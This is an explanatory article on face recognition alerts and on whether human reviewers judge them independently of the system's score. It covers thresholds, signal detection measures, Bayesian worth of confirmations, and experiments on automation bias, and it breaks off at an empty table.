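# Can human reviewers judge a face recognition alert independently of the system's score?

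## What a face recognition alert is and what the reviewer sees

Face recognition software compares face images to work out whether they show the same person. Police forces, border agencies and some shops use it to look for particular people. When a face from a camera resembles a stored face closely enough, the system raises an alert, and a human reviewer usually compares the two images before anyone acts. Police in London arrested 962 people after deploying live face recognition cameras in the year to September 2025, according to the BBC News article *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

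The reviewer's job is to catch the system's mistakes. How well a reviewer can do that depends on what the screen shows, how much time they have, and how good people are at comparing strangers' faces.

### From camera to decision

A live system needs a watchlist, a set of face images of people the police want to find, with notes on who they are and why the police want them. South Wales Police, one of the first British forces to use the technology, usually had 600 to 800 images on its watchlists, according to *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018).

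According to *Live facial recognition*, the College of Policing's guidance for police forces, a camera films people as they walk through a marked-off zone, and software finds the faces in the footage. The software turns each face into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face, and compares it with the template of every image on the watchlist. The image from the camera is called the probe image, and the watchlisted person the system puts forward is called the candidate.

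For each comparison the system computes a similarity score. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias*, explain that this is usually the cosine of the angle between the two templates. If the templates are **a** and **b**, the score is

s = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

which equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. The templates come from a neural network. As the Federation of American Scientists explains in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), developers train the network on pairs of photographs, adjusting it to raise the score when both show one person and to lower it when they show two.

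The system raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold, which the police can change. South Wales Police began in June 2017 with 0.55, the setting their supplier recommended, and got many false alerts. They tried 0.60 at an Elvis festival and got very few alerts, lowered it to 0.57 for a boxing match, and later settled on 0.59 for rugby internationals. Raising the threshold leaves the reviewer fewer false alerts to reject but lets more wanted people pass undetected.

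These numbers mean little outside the system that produced them. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026) requires a threshold above 0.64 for immigration work at ports. Mueller and colleagues used a research system that gave scores from −0.1 to 1 and counted anything over 0.3 as a match. A score of 0.6 would be a confident match in that system but would fall below the Home Office threshold.

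The score measures how similar the two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD*, a legal challenge to the South Wales cameras, the court described the score as indicating "the likelihood that the faces match". The College of Policing more carefully calls it a measure of the extent of similarity. The court's wording is right in that a higher score makes a match more likely, other things being equal. But the probability of a match also depends on how many watchlisted people are in the crowd, and the score contains no information about that.

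Even with the same software and threshold, the share of alerts that are correct depends on how many of the people passing the camera are on the watchlist. OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a committee of forensic specialists in the United States, uses made-up rates to illustrate system performance. It supposes that a system flags 70% of the watchlisted people who pass and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. At those rates, if 10,000 people pass and 10 are on the watchlist, the system raises about 7 true alerts, in which the two images show the same person, and about 10 false ones, so about 41% of alerts are correct. If 100 of the 10,000 are on the watchlist, it raises about 70 true alerts and still only about 10 false ones, so about 88% are correct.

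Operators have little time to act on an alert because the person is still walking, and at an ordinary pace someone covers about 14 metres in ten seconds. Davies and colleagues watched operators in the South Wales vans. When an alert sounded, the operators immediately looked at the two images on the screen, sometimes double-clicking for a wider view of the scene. They decided whether it could be a match and then looked out of the van for the person. Sometimes one operator searched the crowd while another described the face aloud.

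Where officers stand also affects how much time there is to decide. Fussey and Murray, two University of Essex academics who observed six Metropolitan Police trials in 2018 and 2019, found that placing officers close to the cameras left less time for a decision. Placing them further away gave the control room longer to look, but made it more likely that officers would lose the person. OSAC describes some systems that send the first image to pass the threshold, and others that keep tracking the face and send a better image if one comes along. A better image is easier to judge, but waiting for it leaves the reviewer less time.

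More than one person may take part in the decision. Under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), an operator assesses the alert and an officer on the ground makes the final decision on whether to approach. In the Home Office procedure, a police officer reviews the images first and refers only apparent matches to an immigration officer, who therefore knows that a colleague has already judged the images to be an apparent match. Both organisations forbid staff to treat a stop as the automatic result of an alert.

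### What the screen shows

The reviewer's screen shows two images, the face from the camera and the face from the watchlist, in every police document that describes it. OSAC also includes the information held about the watchlisted person, and recommends showing the full video frame to help the reviewer find the right person in the crowd. British Transport Police describe an alert that shows both images, in a system that also gives the reason the person may be of interest to them.

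Operators in South Wales told Davies and colleagues that background information was useful, such as the type of offence a person was listed for. This information helps the reviewer decide how to approach someone who may be carrying a weapon, but not whether the two faces belong to the same person. The reviewer makes both decisions within a few seconds and on the same screen, so the reason for listing is visible while they compare the faces.

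Whether the reviewer also sees the similarity score depends on the product. Some commercial systems show a confidence level beside the faces or colour the alert to indicate it. OSAC's list of what an alert should contain does not include the score, and British Transport Police do not mention it when describing what the operator sees. Even without the number, the reviewer knows before looking at either face that the score passed the threshold for a match, because otherwise there would be no alert.

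### Three kinds of check

Reviewing a live alert is one of several jobs in which a person checks face recognition output. The jobs differ in ways that matter when evidence from one is applied to another.

Detectives with a still image of an unknown suspect can search a database of stored photographs, and the search often returns a list of candidates. NEC, which supplied the South Wales system, describes a search that ranks candidates from the highest similarity score to the lowest for a human to judge. In South Wales, the search ran against about 450,000 custody photographs and returned 200 candidates for each suspect image. Such a list has someone at the top even when the suspect is not in the database. The reviewer has more time than the operator in the van, but has to choose among many faces that were all selected because they resemble the suspect, and the order of the list shows which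 one the system scored highest.

The identity check at a passport desk is one-to-one. The system or an officer compares the traveller's face with the photograph in the document to check whether the traveller is the person they claim to be. There is no search through hundreds of people that could turn up a lookalike, and the traveller is usually standing still and facing forward. Nearly all travellers carry their own passports, so an officer who said "match" to everyone would seldom be wrong. In the first calculation above, which gave 7 true alerts and 10 false ones, an operator who said "match" to every live alert would be wrong more often than right.

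Many controlled experiments use the format of an identity check. Participants see two still photographs side by side, showing either the same person (a match pair) or two different people (a mismatch pair). Like a live alert, this format presents a single candidate to accept or reject, but it leaves out the crowd, the noise and the person walking away.

### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

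Most people think they are good at judging whether two photographs show the same person, probably because they are very good at it with people they know. Someone who has seen a friend tired, laughing, badly lit and ten years younger can recognise that friend in almost any photograph. A reviewer comparing strangers has only the two pictures and must guess whether a difference between them comes from the lighting, the camera, the hairstyle or the fact that they show different people.

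Mueller and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that average accuracy on tests with unfamiliar faces is often only 70 to 80%. Guessing would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs. Accuracy drops further when the viewpoint changes, the image is poor or the photographs were taken years apart. Several groups who check faces for a living do no better on average than untrained volunteers.

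Some pairs of faces are much harder to judge than average. Mueller and colleagues tested their set of 160 photo pairs on 30 people, who were right 64% of the time overall. Accuracy ranged from 97% on the easiest pair to 23% on the hardest. Since 144 of the pairs showed the same man twice, most mistakes must have been failures to recognize that both photos showed the same person. The difficulty therefore includes missing true matches as well as wrongly matching lookalikes.

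A false alert may well be harder to judge than the mismatch pairs in a typical test. The system has compared a passer-by with hundreds of people and picked out one who looks similar, rather than pairing two strangers at random.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A single accuracy figure combines sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer tells match pairs from mismatch pairs, with the criterion, which is how much resemblance the reviewer requires before saying "match". Psychologists separate the two by counting how often a person says "match" to each kind of pair. The table gives invented results for three reviewers who each judge 100 match pairs and 100 mismatch pairs.

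| Reviewer | Match pairs called "match" | Mismatch pairs called "match" | Correct out of 200 | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 20 | 160 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Ben | 90 | 34 | 156 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Carla | 90 | 10 | 180 | 2.6 | 0 |

Write H for the share of match pairs that a reviewer calls "match", and F for the share of mismatch pairs that the reviewer calls "match". Then

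d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A larger d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means a leaning towards "match".

Ben and Anna are equally good at telling faces apart, but Ben requires less resemblance to accept a match. He therefore accepts more of the true matches than Anna does, but also 14 more of the mismatches. A supervisor who counted only the true matches might think he was the better reviewer. Carla is in fact better, since she accepts more true matches and fewer mismatches.

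Overall accuracy can hide this difference, because it also depends on the mix of pairs. If 90% of the pairs were match pairs, Anna would still be right 80% of the time, while Ben would rise to about 88%. Anna could close that gap just by saying "match" more readily, without getting any better at comparing faces. Seeing the system's "match" result before she looks at the pair could make her do that. If an experiment reports only overall accuracy, readers may therefore mistake a change in leaning for a gain in skill.

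Researchers often call such influences automation bias or contextual bias. Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, so that a person accepts its errors. Contextual bias occurs when information that has no bearing on whether the two images match, such as a criminal record, affects the comparison. On an ordinary alert screen, the alert itself can cause automation bias, and the reason the person was listed can cause contextual bias.

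British Transport Police plan to measure the false alert rate twice, once for the system alone and once after the operator has dismissed the alerts that look false. The gap between the two rates partly measures what the operator contributes, but an operator who dismissed every alert would bring the second rate to zero while missing everyone the system had correctly identified. If the operator accepted every alert, the two rates would be the same, and each "match" in the log would only repeat the system's result. Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes, and the question is how much their agreement with an alert adds to the system's result.

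## What independence means and what it adds

An officer who acts on a confirmed alert relies on two results, one from the software and one from a person. The person's result may add a lot if they judged the faces separately, but it adds nothing if they would have confirmed anything the software put forward. "Independent" human review can mean at least three things, and a reviewer can have one kind of independence without the others.

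### Procedural, causal and statistical independence

Procedural independence means the reviewer does not know the system's result when comparing the faces. It depends on what the screen shows and when, so a supervisor can check it by watching the reviewer's screen.

Causal independence means that the reviewer would give the same answer about the same two images whatever score the system had computed. A reviewer who sees the score but manages to ignore it is causally independent, though not procedurally independent.

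Statistical independence means that the reviewer and the system do not tend to make mistakes on the same faces. Suppose a passer-by looks a lot like a man on the watchlist. The system raises a false alert, and a reviewer who has never seen the score compares the two faces and makes the same mistake. The score did not influence the reviewer, but the reviewer's agreement with the system is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same resemblance caused both errors.

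Hiding the score gives a live reviewer only part of the first kind of independence. It conceals whether the score passed the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin, but the alert itself still shows that it passed. After a few shifts, the reviewer also has a rough idea of how often alerts turn out to be right. To hide the fact that an alert occurred, the police would have to mix alerts with pairs that the system had rejected. Experimenters can do that easily, but an operator with a few seconds to find someone in a crowd has no time to review rejected pairs.

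### What a confirmation is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a reviewer's "match". It uses odds, the number of true alerts for each false one:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that an alert is true before anyone reviews it, and the posterior odds are the odds once the reviewer has confirmed it. The likelihood ratio is

share of true alerts the reviewer confirms / share of false alerts the reviewer confirms

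A reviewer who confirms every alert has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds where they were.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 of 100 alerts are true, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. A reviewer who judges the faces alone confirms 85% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.20 = 4.25, which raises the odds that the alert is true to about 38 to 1. The reviewer wrongly confirms 2 of the 10 false alerts.

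Suppose the same reviewer follows the system on 60% of alerts and judges the other 40% as before. The reviewer then confirms 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 94% of the true alerts and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 68% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.4, the posterior odds are about 12 to 1, and the reviewer confirms on average 6.8 of the 10 false alerts.

A supervisor who counted correct decisions would not notice the problem. Working alone, the reviewer gets 84.5 of the 100 alerts right, confirming 76.5 true ones and rejecting 8 false ones. Following the system on most of them raises the total to 87.8, and confirming all 100 without looking would raise it to 90. A reviewer who copies the system also lets fewer wanted people go, but wrongly confirms more of the people in the false alerts.

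How the system influences the reviewer also matters. A reviewer who still compares the faces but accepts less resemblance could confirm the same 94% of true alerts and about 37% of the false ones, rather than 68%, assuming the usual bell-curve model and unchanged sensitivity. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) found something closer to this milder influence. Labels reading "same" or "different" shifted how certain volunteers were that two faces matched, but did not reduce their ability to tell faces apart.

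### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two people must both confirm an alert before an officer acts. If the second is as good as the first, judges the faces separately and makes unrelated mistakes, each confirms 20% of the false alerts and both confirm only 20% of 20%, or 4%, which is 0.4 of the 10 false alerts. The likelihood ratio when both confirm is 4.25 × 4.25, or about 18. However, they both confirm only 65 of the 90 true alerts.

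If the second reviewer copies the first, the pair passes exactly the alerts the first would have passed alone. The log contains two confirmations, but the second has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence. Blind verification, in which the second reviewer does not know the first one's conclusion, is meant to prevent this.

Keeping reviewers apart cannot prevent shared mistakes. If 2 of the 10 false alerts show such close lookalikes that they fool everybody, and the other 8 fool nobody, each reviewer still confirms 20% of false alerts, as before. But the second reviewer confirms the same 2 as the first, even though they have never spoken. The second check then catches no more false alerts and rejects some more true ones, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

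| Illustrative arrangement | True alerts confirmed, of 90 | False alerts confirmed, of 10 | Likelihood ratio | Share of confirmed alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | 90 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| One reviewer, judging the faces alone | 76.5 | 2 | 4.25 | 97.5% |
| One reviewer, following the system on 60% | 84.6 | 6.8 | 1.4 | 92.6% |
| Two reviewers, unrelated mistakes | 65.0 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 99.4% |
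| Second reviewer copies the first | 76.5 | 2 | 4.25 | 97.5% |
| Two reviewers, same 2 lookalikes fool both | 65.0 | 2 | 3.6 | 97.0% |

### Why false alerts are hard to reject

Shared mistakes are a worry with face recognition because false alerts pair different people whose faces the system scored as similar. To the extent that reviewers see the same similarities the system measures, these are the pairs they are most likely to get wrong.

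Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how hard it is for people to tell apart faces that algorithms score as similar. They ran four commercial algorithms on almost nine million comparisons of good-quality portrait photographs and picked out pairs of different people with high similarity scores. They then showed 801 untrained volunteers twelve pairs each, nine of them mismatches, and told them nothing about the algorithms' results, so the volunteers' mistakes could not have come from following the system.

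The researchers sorted the mismatch pairs by the strictest threshold they would pass. The easiest group would pass a threshold that lets through one in 1,000 comparisons of different people, but not one ten times stricter. Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of those pairs. The hardest group would pass a threshold that lets through only one in 100,000, and volunteers wrongly accepted 21%. Volunteers' sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.8 for the easiest group to 1.2 for the hardest. They confirmed 67% of the match pairs, so their likelihood ratio was about 7.9 for the easiest mismatches and 3.2 for the hardest. The invented reviewer above has a likelihood ratio of 4.25, which is between the two.

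These figures do not carry over exactly to a live alert. Edakoth and colleagues made the test hard by choosing the highest-scoring mismatches in each group and matches that scored low among the pairs that passed, but their photographs were far better than a typical street image. The volunteers also saw three mismatches for every match, which may have made them readier to say "different". An operator who knows that most alerts are true would probably be readier to say "same".

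A stricter threshold is still worthwhile. Going from one false match in 1,000 comparisons to one in 100,000 removes 99% of the false matches, which far outweighs the reviewers' higher error rate on those that remain. But the reviewer can contribute less on each remaining one. The choice of software also matters, because volunteers wrongly accepted nearly twice as many of the hardest mismatches from one algorithm as from another, even though the four algorithms were about equally accurate by themselves.

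Correlations between human and machine judgements also show how much the two overlap. Mueller and colleagues asked 111 people who had heard nothing about a face recognition system to rate how similar the faces in each pair looked. Across the match pairs, the average human rating correlated 0.54 with the system's similarity score, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. Across the mismatch pairs, the correlation was 0.43, but there were only 16 of those pairs and the result was not statistically significant.

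*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) used more mismatch pairs, 84, along with 84 match pairs. It compared a system's scores with the share of people who judged each pair correctly. The correlation was 0.56 for match pairs, so people did better on pairs the system scored as more alike. For mismatch pairs it was −0.27, so people did somewhat worse on strangers the system scored as more alike. There were many exceptions. More than 90% of people correctly judged some pairs that scored close to the system's threshold, and fewer than half correctly judged some pairs that scored far from it.

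The mismatch correlation matters most for alerts, since every false alert is a mismatch, and it is the weaker of the two. At −0.27, it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in difficulty between pairs. People evidently see a good deal that the software misses, so a reviewer can add information that the score lacks.

Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, got a more encouraging result than Edakoth's group. They showed people 126 pairs of face images of strangers that two models had jointly mistaken for the same person, and people wrongly accepted only 4.8% of them. Three people rated each pair and the researchers averaged their ratings, which cancels out some individual mistakes. The models were wrong on 6.5% of all pairs, so many of their errors were probably not very close lookalikes. Even so, people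 answered "probably not" more often on these pairs, whereas they gave a plain "no" to strangers the models told apart.

People had the most trouble with same-person pairs that both models had missed. This overlap in errors does little harm in a live system, because a missed match raises no alert and never reaches the reviewer.

### Telling influence from agreement

Suppose an operator confirms an alert with a score of 0.70. The operator may have relied on the score, or the faces may look alike and the operator would have confirmed the alert anyway. One decision cannot show which is true. Neither can a high rate of agreement, because an operator who confirms 91 of 100 alerts could be copying the system or could have received mostly true alerts.

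To measure the system's influence, researchers need judgements of the same pair of faces with and without its result. Mueller and colleagues had each person judge a pair without the system's output and then again with it. This shows directly how a person's answer changes, but the second answer also comes after a second look, and people may stick to their first answer.

Carragher and Hancock avoided showing anyone the same pair twice by splitting their pairs into two sets. Everyone judged one set alone and the other in a second phase, and the researchers varied which set came first so that each pair appeared in both phases for different people. In the second phase, some participants saw the system's verdict, while a control group saw only the word "offline". In the first experiment, participants became readier to say "same" in the second phase whether or not they had any help. Without the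 control group, a reader could easily have attributed this change to the system, when it happens in any long face matching task.

People will tend to agree with a real system's high score even if they never see it, because high scores usually go with faces that really do look alike. Psychologists at Towson University removed this connection in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) by assigning scores to faces at random, so any tendency to favour the high-scoring face must come from the number. Real systems do not assign scores at random, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

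All these methods average over many judgements, so they can show that a score influences reviewers in general, but not that it influenced a particular operator's decision. A police force also cannot work out the influence from its ordinary logs, because they contain only decisions that people made after an alert.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If the system's score influences a reviewer unnoticed, someone later in the process may treat the alert and the reviewer's confirmation as two separate pieces of evidence. OSAC's hypothetical example illustrates the size of this mistake. In it, 10 of 10,000 passers-by are on the watchlist, and there are 7 true alerts for every 10 false ones. A passer-by's odds of being on the watchlist start at about 1 to 999, and an alert raises them to about 0.7 to 1, so the alert has a likelihood ratio of about 700.

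Multiplying the odds by the careful reviewer's likelihood ratio of 4.25 raises them to about 3 to 1, so 75% of confirmed alerts are true. If the reviewer followed the system 60% of the time, the correct ratio is 1.4, and only 49% of confirmed alerts are true. An officer who assumes the reviewer judged independently would then think three in four of these people were wanted, when only about half were. The officer has counted the system's evidence twice, once as the alert and again, unknowingly, as part of the reviewer's opinion.

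The multiplication is valid only if the reviewer's rates were measured on alerts. A reviewer might reject 95% of randomly paired strangers in a training test and still accept many of the lookalikes that a system picks out. Using the training figure in the formula would overstate the value of the reviewer's opinion even if the reviewer had never seen a score.

Information about the case can also get counted twice. Suppose a reviewer sees that the watchlisted man has convictions for robbery and therefore finds the faces a little more alike. A detective then treats the match and the convictions as separate evidence, although the convictions have already influenced the match. The National Commission on Forensic Science in the United States has urged examiners to "draw conclusions solely from the physical evidence", according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated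 Facial Recognition Searches*. If the reviewer follows this advice, the detective can still consider the convictions but counts them only once.

### The case for using the score

A serious argument against independent review is that a good system's similarity score is evidence, and a reviewer who ignores it will make more mistakes than one who weighs it correctly.

Some of the theory comes from experiments on pairs of people. In one, described in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, two people watched two brief displays of striped patches and judged which one contained a patch with slightly different contrast. When they disagreed, they discussed it and settled on a joint answer. The joint answers were better than those of the better partner alone. *Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual explanation, which is that partners share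 how confident they are and can therefore tell who is more likely to be right this time. A similarity score could convey a machine's confidence in the same way, but a bare "match" cannot, because the label is the same whether the match is borderline or nearly certain.

Suppose that half of the same 100 alerts have high scores and half only just passed the threshold, and that 49 of the 50 high-scoring alerts are true but only 41 of the other 50. If the careful reviewer confirms a high-scoring alert, the odds that it is true are about 208 to 1. If the reviewer confirms one that only just passed, the odds are about 19 to 1. A reviewer who knew the score could sensibly require more resemblance for the lower-scoring alerts.

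Signal detection theory puts a figure on the possible gain. If a person has sensitivity d₁ and a system has sensitivity d₂, and their errors are unrelated, the best possible combination has

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

With 1.7 for the person and 2.6 for the system, this gives 3.1, better than either alone. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

d′ = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

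and with ρ = 0.5 the result is about 2.6, which is hardly better than the system alone. Here shared mistakes nearly cancel the benefit of having a person at all. The correlations of about 0.5 that researchers have found for match pairs do not go straight into this formula, because they use averages over many people. A single reviewer also makes random slips that have nothing to do with the system, so the correlation for one person should be lower.

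For the best result, according to Carragher and Hancock, the system has to share its evidence, and the person has to reach an independent decision first and then weigh both by how reliable each has been in the past. Their own participants did not achieve this, and the average aided person did worse than the accurate systems they were working with. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, compared those results with mathematical models of teamwork ranging from the best possible to very poor. The participants' performance was closest to the poorest models, and the researchers called the collaboration "highly inefficient". However, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found a relatively skilled subgroup who gained from working with a system.

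The theory requires the two judgements to be combined, but the reviewer does not have to combine them. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) had a computer do it. They took ratings that 73 people, from students to professional face examiners, had made of 84 pairs of faces without help. They put a machine's scores on the same scale and averaged them with the human ratings. Earlier studies had found that this kind of averaging works about as well as having two people discuss the pair.

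The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen match pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen mismatch pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The machine alone scored 0.947. Averaging its ratings with each person's in turn raised mean accuracy to 0.962, but about a quarter of these pairings did worse than the machine alone. People improved the result when their accuracy was no more than 0.092 below the machine's. When the researchers combined the machine with only those people and used the machine alone for the rest, the mean rose to 0.969.

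A plain average gives a weak judge as much weight as a strong one, which probably explains much of the damage. Better weights might have improved some of the poor pairings. A police force could not adopt the cut-off of 0.092 as a rule, because Phillips and colleagues found it on the same test they used to measure the gain, and a second test with a different machine gave 0.188. But their result answers part of the argument for showing the score, because the score can improve the final decision even if the reviewer does not see it while comparing the faces.

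The score can also help decide which pairs a person should check. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues calculated that having people check the tenth of pairs on which the models were least certain would raise accuracy by about 3 percentage points from 93.5%. The reviewers had judged the faces without seeing the models' answers. A live system can do little of this sorting because the person it flags is already walking away, but a detective searching stored photographs has time for it.

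## Experiments in which reviewers are told the system's verdict

Psychologists first had reason to measure how a system's verdict affects the person checking it because of airport passport control. At an electronic passport gate, an officer at a screen is supposed to overrule the face recognition software when it is wrong. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) pointed out in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* that this arrangement assumes officers judge the faces independently of the software, and that nobody knew whether they could.

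Fysh and Bindemann, like most later researchers, added a verdict of "same" or "different" to an ordinary face matching test. A live alert resembles only the half of these trials labelled "same", because its verdict is always "match". The trials closest to a false alert are those in which pictures of two different people are labelled "same".

### Ignoring the label, checking it and learning to trust it

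Fysh and Bindemann ran three experiments, each with 30 students and 210 pairs of faces. Only 15 of the pairs were mismatches, because impostors are rare at a border. One photograph in each pair was taken in even lighting against a plain background, and the other came from a student identity card. A coloured label in the corner read "same", "different" or "unresolved". The label was right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the other 20%, where the students had to decide unaided. Different students saw the same pair with different labels, so the wrongly labelled pairs were no harder than the rest.

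In one experiment, the researchers told the students that some labels were wrong and that they should ignore them all. The students could not ignore the labels completely. They were right on 81% of match pairs when the label was correct and 72% when it was wrong. For mismatch pairs, the figures were 69% and 61%.

Another 30 students got the same warning but were told to check each pair carefully rather than to ignore the label. The gap in accuracy between correctly and wrongly labelled pairs was about twice as large in this group. On match pairs, accuracy was 85% with correct labels and 66% with wrong ones. On mismatch pairs, it was 70% and 48%, so the students accepted slightly more than half of the mismatch pairs labelled "same".

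The instruction to ignore the label may therefore have weakened its influence, but did not remove it. The weakening is uncertain because the difference Fysh and Bindemann found between the two groups' accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. A police force that only tells its operators to disregard the alert should not expect independent judgements.

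In the remaining experiment, the researchers tried to build trust in the labels. Every "same" or "different" label was correct for the first 140 pairs, and during the first 70 the students were told after each answer whether they were right. Wrong labels appeared only in the last 70 pairs. In those pairs, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on match pairs when the label was wrong than when it was correct, and 39 points lower on mismatch pairs.

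This result is worrying for any system that is usually right, but the 39-point figure is uncertain. Each student saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch in the last 70 pairs, so half of the comparison comes from just 30 answers. Besides trust, the feedback also taught the students to expect matches, since 65 of the first 70 pairs were matches. Accuracy on "unresolved" mismatches was only 40% in this experiment, compared with 63% and 69% in the other two, probably because the students had become more inclined to say "same" whatever the label.

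Students who had to check each pair also overruled 15% of the correct "same" labels and 30% of the correct "different" ones. Even so, they were right on about 79% of the pairs labelled "same" or "different", slightly more than the 75% they would have got right by copying the labels.

### A change of leaning rather than of skill

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that students who had learned to trust the labels might be paying attention to them instead of the faces. If so, the students should have become worse at telling match pairs from mismatch pairs. Alternatively, a label might change only how much resemblance a person requires before judging two faces a match. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* tested which explanation was right.

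The researchers recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who failed a simple check with celebrity faces. The rest judged the same 12 pairs of faces on paper, half of them matches, using a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw no labels. Among the others, half the volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels were right half the time and contained no information about the faces.

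| Label | Match pairs called "same" | Mismatch pairs called "same" | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Volunteers' criterion for judging two faces to be the same shifted with the label, and the differences in sensitivity were small enough to be chance. Near the middle of the scale, changing the label moved responses by about one full step, such as from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces were the same. Volunteers were evidently still looking at the faces, but they accepted less resemblance when the label read "same".

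The experiment could have missed a small loss of sensitivity, since the estimate for pairs labelled "same" was a little lower than the others. But Fysh and Bindemann's results fit the same explanation. A rough calculation from the average answers of the students who checked each pair gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0 with the label "same", 0.9 with "different" and 1.1 with "unresolved". The criterion changed much more, from about −0.5 with "same" to 0.1 with "different".

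Some volunteers in Maryland were told that the labels came from a computer, and others that they came from a person. Before starting, 8% of the first group said they did not trust computers to identify someone, while 18% of the second group said they did not trust other people to do so. Yet the labels had almost the same effect in both groups. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised the rate at which volunteers wrongly accepted mismatched pairs by 8.7 percentage points in the computer group and 8.3 points in the person group.

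In some procedures, such as the Home Office's, two people check an alert in turn. If the Maryland result applies there, the police officer's opinion would influence the immigration officer about as much as the software's verdict would.

### Harder faces and less time

A reviewer who cannot see a face well has more reason to rely on the system. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the Maryland test with 150 people. Some saw the original photographs, and others saw the same photographs with a grey mask drawn over the lower part of one face. The system's verdicts were again random.

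Without masks, the criterion differed by 0.21 between the two verdicts, almost exactly as in the earlier experiment. With masks, the difference was 0.45. People wrongly accepted as matches 13% of the masked pairs that showed different people when the verdict was "different" and 33% when it was "same". Accuracy was much lower with masks, but people were just as confident in their answers. They apparently did not notice that they were worse at telling the faces apart and were relying more on the system.

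Barragan and colleagues then gave 497 other people a warning about the algorithm's accuracy. They told some that the algorithm was correct 65% of the time and others that it was correct 95% of the time, and repeated the figure beside every masked pair. It was actually correct half the time for everyone. The verdict now moved the criterion by only 0.16 in the 65% group and 0.25 in the 95% group. Even telling people that the algorithm was correct 95% of the time seemed to reduce its influence, perhaps because it reminded them that the algorithm could be wrong.

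The evidence for this warning is limited because the second study had no group that judged masked faces with a verdict but no accuracy figure. The researchers had to compare its participants with the masked group from the first study, and only the 65% group differed significantly. The warning also did not make people more accurate. They were right on 67 to 70% of masked pairs with it and 63 to 70% without it.

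Difficulty had a similar effect when the verdicts came from a real system that the researchers had deliberately made worse. For *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) recruited 320 people online to judge 30 pairs of faces each, from either a moderately hard set or a very hard one. Most participants answered first, then saw the system's suggestion and similarity score and could change their answer. Depending on the group, the suggestions were right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time, or their accuracy rose or fell during the test. On the very hard pairs, wrong suggestions misled people more easily, and people were worse at telling whether the system was accurate.

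People who review live alerts also have little time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a system they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. The verdict improved accuracy most when the faces had appeared for the shortest time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell at all three durations. The faces disappeared before people gave either answer, so nobody could look again after seeing the verdict, whereas an operator in a police van usually can, at least for a few seconds.

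Reviewers are most likely to follow the system's answer when they view a poor street image in a hurry, which is also when a second opinion would be most useful.

### Help from an accurate system

Carragher and Hancock criticised the earlier experiments for using labels that were wrong far too often and were unrelated to how a real system scored the faces. Fysh and Bindemann also did not measure how well their students performed without labels, apart from the "unresolved" pairs. Carragher and Hancock therefore based their verdicts on a real face recognition network. It had judged all 168 of their pairs correctly, so they created errors by reversing its verdict on selected pairs. In four of the five experiments, these were the pairs scoring closest to its threshold.

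The table gives people's average accuracy on the 84 pairs they judged alone and the 84 they judged with verdicts.

| What participants received | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with verdicts | Accuracy of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
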